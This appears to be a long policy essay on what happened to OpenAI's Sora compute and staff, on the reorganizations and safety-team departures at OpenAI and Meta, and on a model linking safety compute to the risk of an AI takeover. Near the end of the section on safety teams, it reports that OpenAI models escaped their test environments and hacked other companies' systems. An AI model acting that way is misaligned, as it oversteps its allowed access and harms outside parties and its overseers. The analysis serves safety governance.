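OpenAI kept most of the Sora research team, as far as is known, and gave it a narrower job. A spokesperson said in a statement published by Engadget that the team would "focus on world simulation research to advance robotics". This was a small change of direction for the researchers. At the launch of Sora 2, OpenAI wrote that the team had been working on world simulation since the first Sora model in February 2024.

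Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, left OpenAI in April 2026, within weeks of the shutdown announcement, according to eWEEK's *Bill Peebles Leaves OpenAI After Sora Shutdown* (2026). By autumn he was starting a video company with the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* describes a plan to train its own models and sell to filmmakers. OpenAI lost a senior scientist by closing the app, and he continued working on video generation rather than moving to safety research.

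The plan for the rest of the team lasted less than eight months. In November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its separate robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the researchers moved to the main research organization under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, while the hardware and applied staff went to Brockman's part of the company. Altman had announced the team 166 days earlier, with 19 job openings, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026).

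OpenAI presented the move as a way to speed up robotics. At the beginning of 2026, its researchers assumed the best route to capable robots was to build on models like Sora. They changed their minds when general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra proved able to control robots directly. According to 宋, Nvidia reported in October that Astra scored 74.8% on the robotics benchmark RoboLab-120 and beat a specialized system. That score depended on a setup built with Codex, and the model scored 66.3% when it worked directly.

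It is unclear how many of Sora's former researchers were on the robotics team when it closed. Those who were have probably moved to general models, which is capability research. The change weakens OpenAI's original case for Sora as a step toward AGI. If a language model can learn to control robots without a video model, the years spent on video contributed less to the race than the company expected, and critics who called Sora a distraction from AGI were more right than they seemed in 2025.

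That would also make Sora's researchers a better example for the delay argument than its chips. While they worked on video, they were not working on the models that turned out to matter more. Someone who wants AGI to arrive later might then regret that OpenAI moved them.

### Talks on bringing Sora back

In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was discussing reviving Sora through Peebles's new company. The startup would adapt the model for professional filmmaking and sell it as software or a service, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. OpenAI would receive shares in the startup. The two sides had not settled whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which developers normally guard closely. Sharing them would be less risky than usual because Peebles already knows how OpenAI trained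 the model.

No deal was public by early December. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, from later in October, still describes Katzenberg and Peebles as starting their company.

A deal on these terms would probably take little from OpenAI's research. If the startup rented its own chips, OpenAI would hold a stake in a video business without supplying the compute that made Sora expensive. The product would also be a creative tool for paying professionals rather than a scrolling feed.

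It would matter more to someone who cares about the industry's total use of chips. Google and xAI continued with video after OpenAI stopped, and the startup could compete with OpenAI for rented chips. If enough of Sora's users moved to other video generators, the extra compute those companies used would have offset part of what OpenAI saved.

### Whether any of it reached safety research

The published accounts of the closure list coding and business products, Spud, and robotics as destinations for Sora's resources, and none mentions safety research.

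This silence is weak evidence, because journalists would probably never hear about a small transfer. On the lower cost estimate, Sora's budget would have paid to rent about 21,000 H100s. If OpenAI had spread these across its work in the proportions that Gan assumes, safety research would have received about 1,000 of them, or 0.06% of the company's chips at the end of 2025.

A large transfer of Sora's chips to safety research would have been more likely to become public than a small one. OpenAI would have had good reason to announce it, since people had spent months accusing the company of abandoning its mission for videos. If a large transfer had a 70% chance of becoming public and a small one had a 5% chance, someone who initially thought a large transfer as likely as none should lower its probability from 50% to about 23% after hearing nothing. The probability of a small transfer would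 fall only from 50% to about 49%. These chances are guesses, but they show why the lack of reports is evidence against safety research having received most of Sora's chips, and hardly any evidence against its having received its usual share.

The reports about Spud are better evidence than the silence because they describe where chips went. They don't rule out a modest gain for OpenAI's safety teams. OpenAI could have given them a few of the chips it later freed from the app and the API, or chips from elsewhere once its coding products had enough.

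At launch, OpenAI credited 25 people with keeping Sora's users safe, and much of their work disappeared with the app. Some of it had been urgent, such as OpenAI's crackdown on clips of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and others after families and an actors' union protested (AP, 2026). No public account describes where these people went. Their experience would be more useful for preventing misuse of another product than for alignment research, and Sora's developer access still needed some of them until September.

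The evidence about Altman's attention is clearer, and it suggests that closing Sora did not leave him more time for safety. On the day of the announcement, he handed oversight of safety to Chen and oversight of security to Brockman, according to reporting by The Information cited by Axios. The change was meant to let him concentrate on raising capital and securing data centers. It might have improved safety decisions if Chen, who is closer to the research, had more time for them than Altman did. But Altman's own freed attention went to getting more compute, and most of Sora's chips had already gone to products.

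### A closure that OpenAI chose

OpenAI closed Sora because it wanted the chips more for another use, so it is hardly surprising that they went there. A better test of where chips go when a product closes would be a court suddenly ordering a developer to shut down a feed. The developer would then have to find a use for chips it had not planned to move, and might spread them more widely.

Where Sora's compute went in March 2026 is good evidence of what the app was displacing by the end, but weaker evidence of what it displaced during its first months. In September 2025, OpenAI did not yet need chips for Spud. If it had decided not to launch Sora then, it might have used the compute for experiments, ChatGPT or a little more safety research.

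OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to earn money, which gave it more reason to move chips to paying customers. In the spring, the Journal reported that the company might go public as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, and Shao reports that it was later preparing for a possible offering in early 2027. OpenAI has not published how it divided Sora's compute, so the evidence about individual chips comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal and The Information.

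Even so, OpenAI has made similar choices in robotics. It wound down its first robotics team in 2020 as it concentrated on large language models, and it disbanded the new one in 2026 because general-purpose models had overtaken specialized ones. According to 宋, OpenAI habitually folds a project into its main work once it decides that the project is no longer on the shortest path to AGI, or that a general model will soon do the same job. Including Sora, three closures have sent resources toward the company's main models. All three come from one company, but they make it less likely that Spud was an exception.

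OpenAI went from promoting new editing tools to ending the app in about a week, despite a famous partner and a large launch. This is some evidence against critics' fear that a feed will become impossible to give up, although Sora had few loyal users and very little revenue to protect. A feed that earned billions from advertising would be much harder to close.

If Meta closed Vibes, it might also use the freed chips differently. Its advertising business could use them to choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram, which are larger engagement products.

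## Whether consumer reorganizations draw away researchers and leaders

Sora's research team was a small part of OpenAI. A reorganization can shift much more effort than a single app can, because it changes whom thousands of people report to and which projects their managers favor. OpenAI and Meta both reorganized in the months before they launched their feeds. OpenAI gave its consumer business a separate division, while Meta combined research and products in one organization.

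### OpenAI's applications division

On 7 May 2025, almost five months before the Sora app launched, Altman told staff in a message published by OpenAI (2025) that Fidji Simo would join as chief executive of Applications. Simo was then running the grocery delivery company Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board. Altman wrote that the new division brought together existing business and operational teams. He said that Research, Compute and Safety Systems would continue to report directly to him, and that he would focus more on them.

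In principle, hiring Simo to run products should have given Altman more time for research and safety. *The power shift inside OpenAI*, a Verge newsletter from August 2025, predicted that Simo would oversee most of the company's employees. It listed five other executives who would report to Altman, including Mark Chen for research and Johannes Heidecke for safety. Altman told the newsletter's writer, "I can't run four companies," and explained that OpenAI had become a consumer technology company, an infrastructure project, a research lab and a collection of newer ideas such as robots and devices.

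The newsletter also described Altman as more interested in financing data centers and starting a brain-computer interface company than in daily management. Much of the time that Simo saved him probably went to those projects. In March 2026, less than eleven months after promising to give safety more of his attention, he handed oversight of it to Chen to concentrate on capital and data centers. Consumer products don't seem to have been what drew him away from safety.

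Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*, reports that Simo's first task under Altman was to address concerns about users' mental health. This is safety work, though it differs from controlling a more capable model, and it is a reason not to assume that everyone in a product division works against safety.

### The "code red"

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had just released Gemini 3, which did better than OpenAI's models on several tests. Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal, and to generate better images. Invezz (2025) reported that the teams responsible for it would hold daily calls, and that he encouraged other employees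 to switch projects temporarily if that would speed up the work.

This is the most direct example of OpenAI moving people toward a consumer product, but most of the projects OpenAI is known to have delayed were also commercial. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) lists advertising, shopping agents and Pulse, a more proactive version of the assistant. Invezz adds health agents. Neither list includes safety research or Sora, for which OpenAI signed its Disney deal the same month.

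The surge was also partly capability research. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, told a conference in December that a big part of it was raising the rate of improvement "in focus areas within the models", according to Fortune (2025). A researcher who switched to ChatGPT might therefore have done much the same kind of work as before, with a nearer deadline. Not all of the delays lasted, either. OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT by February, although Invezz had described the advertising experiments as paused indefinitely.

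OpenAI has not disclosed how many people switched or which teams they came from. If a few alignment researchers spent December making ChatGPT more reliable, the loss was probably small. It would matter more if the company declared such emergencies several times a year, because interruptions disrupt long projects the most.

### Research departures and Chen's denial

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research and losing senior staff as a result. The article, reprinted in the Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), draws on interviews with ten current and former employees, who said the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind the chatbot.

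The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E were among those that lost out, and they felt neglected and under-resourced because the company considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. Four months after the Sora app launched, the researchers who built its model were complaining that their work was losing priority, whereas critics of feeds expect a popular app to keep gaining it.

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the work on reasoning models, left in January after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knows. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more compute and staff, leading to a standoff with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing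 language models were more promising. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left in 2025 after suggesting that OpenAI was drifting from impartial research toward work that promoted the company.

A lab with no consumer products could have had the same argument about continual learning. Pressure to improve ChatGPT probably made it harder to fund both approaches, but the work Tworek wanted to do was also capability research. Someone worried about AI risk might not regret the refusal much, since a model that keeps changing after release would be harder to test.

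Chen rejected the article's account, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. The estimates of R&D's share of OpenAI's compute in 2025, which range from about half to 62%, allow a rough check of his claim. For it to be true, long-term research would have to make up at least four-fifths of R&D compute at the highest estimate and nearly all of it at the lowest.

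That is possible only if "long-term research" includes most of the work on language models. Chen seems to have meant it that way, because he described OpenAI's roadmap as leading to an automated researcher. If so, he and the ten employees may agree on most of the facts, namely that OpenAI was still doing a great deal of research but had become much less willing to fund research on anything other than language models.

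### Who runs OpenAI now

Simo's division was turning away from consumer novelties by March 2026, when she told staff to pause "side quests". Axios reports that she told employees the company was "orienting aggressively" toward high-productivity uses. She stepped down in July after a medical leave and stayed on as an adviser. *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business. By late August the infrastructure teams also reported to him, according to a summary of a TechCrunch article by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

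| Area | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and other products | Simo | Brockman |
| Data centers and chips | Brockman | Sachin Katti, under Brockman |
| Research | Chen | Chen |
| Safety | Heidecke, reporting to Altman | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |

Brockman is the clearest case of a technical leader moving toward products. He told reporters in July that he had been "very focused" on compute and building models the year before, but now concentrated on the "compute-powered economy". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who said he was meeting more customers than ever. It also reports that he aimed to overtake Anthropic among business customers, a goal that had little to do with engagement products. He took on the product business because Simo was ill, and she might otherwise have kept it.

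More than a dozen executives left OpenAI around that time, apparently for very different reasons. One source told Axios that the company was finally clearing out leaders who had underperformed, while Brockman presented the changes as a shift in corporate focus. InternetUA cited health and the cuts to side projects. Chris Malone, who ran the data centers and had reported directly to Brockman, left after a reorganization put Katti in charge of infrastructure. A demotion is enough to explain his departure, without any transfer of resources to a consumer product.

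### Meta's superintelligence lab

Meta reorganized its AI staff twice in the summer of 2025. On 30 June its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, quotes Zuckerberg's memo, which placed four things in the new organization:

- the teams that built Meta's foundation models
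- the AI product teams
- FAIR, Meta's older laboratory for fundamental research
- a new lab to develop the next generation of models.

In August, Wang divided the organization into groups for research, training, products and infrastructure, whose leaders all report to him. Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, leads the research group. Goldman writes that Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, leads "product and applied research".

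One would expect a feed to absorb researchers from Friedman's group, because its applied scientists and product teams share a boss. Zhao's researchers have some protection, since Friedman would have to persuade Zhao or appeal to Wang if Vibes needed one of them. Wang had told staff that the new structure would help them reach superintelligence with "more velocity over the long term".

In October 2025 Meta then cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and from the product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new lab. Because the cuts affected product staff as well as researchers, they look more like a decision to rely on a small team to build the next models than a transfer of scientists to consumer apps. Yann LeCun, who had co-founded FAIR, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence and, like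 Tworek, was leaving a company that was concentrating on them.

None of Wang's four groups had safety as its stated focus. Meta may well do safety research inside them, but without a separate safety team to follow, outsiders would find it hard to notice if people moved from safety to Vibes.

### The models Meta rented for Vibes

Meta launched Vibes with outside models, so its researchers did not have to supply the models for the launch. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025), published about two weeks earlier, gives the terms of Meta's contract with one of the two suppliers. Meta would pay Black Forest Labs $35 million in the first year and $105 million in the second, according to a person familiar with the contract.

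The $140 million comes to $2.7 million per researcher per year if spread over two years and a team of 26, the number of researchers credited on Sora 2. Renting a model was therefore not especially cheap, but it meant Meta didn't have to assign scarce staff to the job. Meta probably also used the technology outside Vibes, in which case the feed accounts for only part of the cost.

The second payment is three times the first, so Meta apparently expected to rely more on outside technology over time. It was willing to do this even in advertising, its main business. The Decoder's *Meta launches AI video feed "Vibes," considers using Google's Gemini for ads* mentions talks with Google about using Gemini models to target Meta's ads better.

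A company that rents a model still needs staff to build the feed's ranking system, moderate clips and design editing tools. Meta had added a range of editing tools by February 2026, according to Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed*. But engineers with these skills are common at Meta, and few of them would otherwise be working on alignment.

Meta expanded Vibes while OpenAI was preparing to close Sora. According to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*, Meta cited "strong early traction" as its reason for testing a separate app but gave no user numbers. Meta told investors that people had generated three times as much content in the Meta AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today thought this comparison was a little misleading, because Meta had launched Vibes only in September 2025.

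An undated Meta help page lists Vibes and Meta AI as separate apps that are "not yet available everywhere". Vibes therefore seems to be more than an experiment inside another app, though it is unclear how widely it is available. If Meta has since replaced the rented video models with its own, the feed now takes more of Meta's researchers' time than it did at launch.

### How a reorganization can shift effort

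Changing reporting lines matters because a manager in charge of both research and a product can move people between them without asking anyone. Friedman can do this at Meta. At OpenAI, until Brockman took over products, a dispute between research and Applications would have gone up to Altman. These reporting lines are fairly well documented, but their effect on daily work is not.

OpenAI's head of safety reported to Altman in 2025, to Chen after March 2026, and since July has reported to Glaese, who presumably reports to Chen. Each extra manager can settle a dispute before it reaches the chief executive. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes a memo in which Chen argued that integration gives safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics expect a safety team inside research to have less power to delay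 a launch. Either way, OpenAI put safety under research rather than under the people who run ChatGPT.

The best evidence concerns how OpenAI's top executives approve compute. Researchers have to apply to them for computing "credits". Several people close to the company told the Financial Times that applicants who did not work on language models often received nothing, or too little to validate their ideas.

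If an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a month to give a convincing result, a team that receives 600 may learn almost nothing. Gan assumes that research slows less than proportionally when compute shrinks, which may be reasonable for a whole company but doesn't apply to a small team with only one project. A safety team outside the main language-model effort would be in this position, although the article gives no example of executives refusing compute to such a team.

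Usage targets could shift researchers' effort less visibly than a reorganization. If a company judges a division by its daily users, managers will ask researchers for work that brings people back, and researchers who want good reviews will tend to agree. The evidence for this is thin. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Goldman that Meta depended less on research and was using AI to increase its daily users. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's lasting advantage was now its users' behavior, not its research. Investors who agree with her have little reason to reward long-term research, but neither remark shows that a researcher's pay or promotion depended on usage.

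Hiring and promotion determine who makes these decisions a few years later. In August 2025, OpenAI recruited Ashley Alexander, who had co-led product at Instagram, to run its health products. It hired many others from Meta, which worried some of its staff. The evidence on promotion is limited to impressions. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that people outside the main projects "always felt like a second-class citizen".

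Competition for the most senior researchers had little to do with feeds. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of compute. Zuckerberg's June memo named 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to work on superintelligence. If all 11 were among the people Luan had in mind, Meta had hired at least 7% of that group from rivals in a few weeks.

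### Whether safety teams lost people to products

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is the closest known example of a safety leader moving to product work. He ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could help cause catastrophes, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In spring 2025 he became an intern on a team working on healthcare applications. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and geopolitics, quotes him as saying he wanted to return to building things after years in management. He seems to have moved by choice, and a healthcare tool is not really an engagement product.

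Other senior people mostly went elsewhere.

| Who | Role at OpenAI | When | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | head of Preparedness | July 2024 | reasoning research at OpenAI |
| John Schulman | alignment lead | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Lilian Weng | safety lead | November 2024 | later Thinking Machines Lab |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | head of Preparedness | spring 2025 | healthcare applications at OpenAI |
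| Andrea Vallone | head of model policy research | January 2026 | Anthropic |
| Mission alignment team (seven people) | promoting OpenAI's mission | early 2026 | other OpenAI teams |

Three of the five named people joined rivals, one moved to capability research and one moved to a product. The destinations of most of the mission alignment team are not public. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He left OpenAI later that year. Some of his colleagues may have gone to product teams, but the team's job was to promote the company's mission, so it was not a typical alignment research team.

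A safety researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic can continue doing safety research, and may accomplish more there with more compute. A count of departures from one company therefore overstates the harm to safety research as a whole. A move to product work or capability research is a more definite loss.

A consumer product can occupy safety staff without moving them to another team, so an organization chart would not show the diversion. Vallone's case is an example. Two people familiar with her departure told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Without the chatbot, she might have worked on some other risk. The people credited with keeping Sora's users safe were in a similar position.

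Products can also discourage safety staff and lead them to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August. He described the departures as people "sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. If his count is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of that group more than a year before it launched a feed. The count comes from one person who had already left, and it does not show how many of the departing staff OpenAI replaced. Companies rarely publish headcounts for safety work, so there is little else to compare it with.

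Most of the people who explain these departures have something to gain from their version. A researcher about to raise money or join a competitor benefits if the old employer looks hostile to research, while a manager at a company preparing to sell shares benefits if it looks united. The Financial Times spoke to ten people from a company of thousands, and unhappy employees are usually more willing to talk. But the current employees who spoke risked their jobs, and several people complained about refused requests for compute independently of Tworek's dispute.

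Outsiders can't always tell whether a team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Axios noted that Wired had described a messy reorganization of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models, just as those models were found to have escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems. By then, Sora had been closed for three months and OpenAI was preparing to go public.

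## Whether safety work is short of compute, and who should give it up

Most of the chips that OpenAI took from Sora seem to have gone to its coding and business products. This held back safety research only if safety researchers could have done useful work with those chips. A safety team is short of compute if giving it another thousand chips would lower risk more than leaving them in their present use. A team with a small share of the total isn't necessarily short, because it may need few chips or may run out of people and ideas first.

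### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

OpenAI's pledge of compute to its alignment team is the best-known sign that safety researchers wanted more. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023, over four years.

That is much less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI would later own or rent. If "secured" meant roughly the 0.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity that OpenAI was renting at the end of 2023, a fifth of it was about 2% of what the company rented two years later. The pledge may have been larger, since "secured" could also include unbuilt data centers. But OpenAI could have kept the pledge in full while the team's share of its compute shrank every year.

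OpenAI fell well short of even this. If Tech Brew's figure of 1% to 2% refers to the same total as the pledge, the team got at most a tenth of what the company had promised. Executives may have refused the team's requests, or the team may have seldom asked. When he resigned, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, which makes the first explanation more likely.

Outside researchers have asked for more than OpenAI pledged. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked developers to spend at least a third of their R&D budgets on safety and the ethical use of AI. Those budgets include salaries, so a developer could meet the target while giving safety much less than a third of its chips.

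### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic published figures on its own research in September 2026. About 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The figure is rough. Gan points out that Anthropic used best-effort labels to decide which work counted as safety. A single week also may not be typical, since a large training run that week would have lowered safety's share.

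Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. IT之家 reports that the estimate leaves out work that advances both capability and safety, as well as the compute used to run the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous uses. The company also cautioned that the share doesn't measure its whole effort on safety, because safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of R&D compute that goes to AI-driven research. IT之家's account is more detailed and probably right. If so, safety's share of Anthropic's AI-driven research is about twice its share of the company's research compute overall.

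If R&D takes between 60% and 73% of Anthropic's compute, the 6% of R&D compute that goes to safety research is about 4% of the total. Gan assumes 5% of the total, which is about 9% of research compute, so safety gets a somewhat larger share in Gan's scenario than Anthropic measured. Counting the work that serves both purposes could close the gap.

Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish the same figures. It tracks compute partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the options Anthropic discussed include reserving compute for safety and limiting how much compute AI research agents may use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in independent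 evaluators to monitor these figures from inside the company, but for now Anthropic is the only source for the 6% figure.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants every frontier developer to report regularly how it uses its compute, and outside auditors to check the reports. Such reports could reveal much of what remains unknown about Sora, especially if they listed free products separately. Current commitments don't include this kind of reporting. Gan notes that six AI and chip companies agreed in a White House accord in September 2026 to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

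Auditors would also need to agree on what counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that counts doubtful cases as capability research, because a company under a limit would be tempted to relabel its work. It exempts some narrow safety work and narrow product development, so building the editing tools for a video feed would probably not count as capability research. A developer's official safety share would probably shrink under these rules, even if its researchers did the same work as before.

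### AI agents that do safety research

Safety teams have often been small, which limited how many chips they could use. AI agents are changing this because they let a developer turn compute directly into research.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of compute.

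Agents like these make compute more useful to safety, but the demonstration also shows that some safety research is cheap. Anthropic spent about $430 million a week on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If R&D took at least 60% of that and safety got 6% of R&D, safety research used more than $15 million of compute a week, enough to pay for over 800 projects like the April demonstration. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be short of chips for experiments of that size. A shortage is more plausible for work on the largest models, where researchers may have to repeat expensive training to test whether a method still works.

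In the April demonstration, Anthropic chose the problem for the agents, and a score measured how well they did. Much safety research has no such score, and someone has to decide which problems deserve the effort.

A safety team with ten times the compute could run ten times as many experiments, but people would probably still have to choose most of the questions and decide which results to trust. That would make senior researchers' time scarcer. Closing a video feed would do little to relieve this shortage, because most of the people who build video models are not experts in judging alignment research.

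Agents also speed up capability research. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Amodei argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan notes that this is a reason for optimism but doesn't give a regulator a number to plan with.

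### How Gan's model works

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is about whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Its scenario is the 18-month takeoff period described earlier, in which 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

Safety research has diminishing returns to compute, just as capability research does. If *s* is safety's share of compute, researchers learn at

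*y* = ½ + ½ √(*s* / 0.05)

times their usual speed. The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer finds out by studying models that people already use. The second half rises with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% gives

*y* = ½ + ½ √2 ≈ 1.21,

so researchers learn 21% faster.

At the usual speed, researchers add about 0.086 to the stock of safety knowledge each month, or 1.55 over the 18 months. Every 0.69 halves the danger, so by the end a model at a given capability and pace is about a fifth as dangerous as it would be without that knowledge.

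The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*),

where *H* is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. At full speed *H* is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

Customers lose something when safety takes their compute. Gan values what they receive by its square root, so the last chip they use is worth half as much as the average one. If their share falls from 45% to *i*, they lose

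1 − √(*i* / 0.45)

of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. In the main example, Gan lets a regulator take 11.5% of that value. This reduces customers' share to 35.2% and raises safety's to 14.8%, while capability research keeps its 50%. Researchers then learn about 36% faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7% without delaying any new capability.

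The same sacrifice lowers the probability more if it comes early. If safety work gets about 26% of compute for the first three-tenths of the progress in capability and 5% after that, the probability falls to 52.1%. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. A developer that wanted to give a feed's chips to safety work would do better to close the feed early than to wait until its models became dangerous.

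### Where five points of compute could go

Suppose a video feed uses five of the 45 points of compute that serve customers. That is slightly more than the 4% in the earlier example, and probably about what Sora used for most of its life. The table applies Gan's formulas to several uses of those five points. In the last row, the feed stays open and the five points for safety come from capability research instead.

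| Change | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
| Feed's chips go to safety | 50% | 10% | 40% | 18 months | 65% |
| Feed's chips go to capability research | 55% | 5% | 40% | 17.5 months | 76% |
| Feed's chips go to all other uses in proportion | 52.6% | 5.3% | 42.1% | 17.7 months | 75% |
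| Capability research gives five points to safety | 45% | 10% | 45% | 18.6 months | 63% |

In two of the rows, capability research gets more than half of all compute. Gan's policies never allow this, so those rows apply the formulas outside the range Gan considers. They go only slightly beyond that range, but their results are less reliable than the others.

The feed's chips do by far the most good if the developer gives them all to safety research. Researchers then learn 21% faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls by ten percentage points. If the developer gives them to capability research instead, the takeoff period ends about half a month sooner and the chance of catastrophe rises by one percentage point.

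If the developer divides the chips in its usual proportions, the risk hardly changes, because safety researchers learn about 1% faster but have nine fewer days to work. In this scenario, one extra point of compute for safety roughly offsets the danger added by ten extra points for capability research, and the developer normally divides compute in that same one-to-ten ratio. So closing the feed lowers the risk only if safety gets more than its usual share of the chips.

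At a developer that follows this pattern, critics who say the feed takes chips from safety work and defenders who say it slows the race both have a weak case. Neither effect makes the world noticeably more or less dangerous.

The last row has the lowest risk. Taking five points from capability research lowers risk slightly more than taking them from the feed, because safety researchers also gain 18 days. The drawback is that everyone waits 18 days longer for better models.

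### Customers or capability research

Gan compares taking compute for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, by how much danger each removes for a given loss of value to customers. Starting from the allocation with 14.8% for safety, a percentage point taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers. But it also delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. Gan assumes that when that period ends, customers get nearly all the compute no longer needed for capability research, which raises their share to 95%, so they lose a lot of value from even a short delay. When Gan includes that loss, taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger for each unit of value lost.

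The answer changes if capability research starts with a larger share of compute, because each percentage point it gives up is then a smaller fraction of what it has, and losing it slows research less. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the better source of extra compute for safety, regardless of how much of the freed compute customers could use.

Frontier developers' research shares seem to fall on both sides of 64%. Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, which suggests that taking compute from customers would have sacrificed less there. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so research may have taken 73% or more. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that its extra safety compute should come from capability work, since its customers are already short of compute. But those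 accounts don't separate research from free users and internal use, so Anthropic's research share could still be below 64%.

According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement says that the company has delayed releases and initially limited who could use new models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. Neither step necessarily takes compute from anyone, but both make customers wait for new models.

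In other proposals, nearly all the reallocated compute comes from capability research. In an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a developer cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Customers' share rises by 32 percentage points. The share for safety research and other work that doesn't advance capability rises from 4% to 11%, and so does the share for safety classifiers. The main aim of this plan, and of the proposal for a minimum customer share, is to slow development, so it makes sense that most of the freed compute goes to customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year, but they think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

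For a developer that devotes that much compute to capability research, closing a video feed is an odd first step toward freeing compute for safety work. Closing a feed that used 5% of the developer's compute would free 5 percentage points, while the change that Larsen and Dean describe would free 45.

### What the numbers depend on

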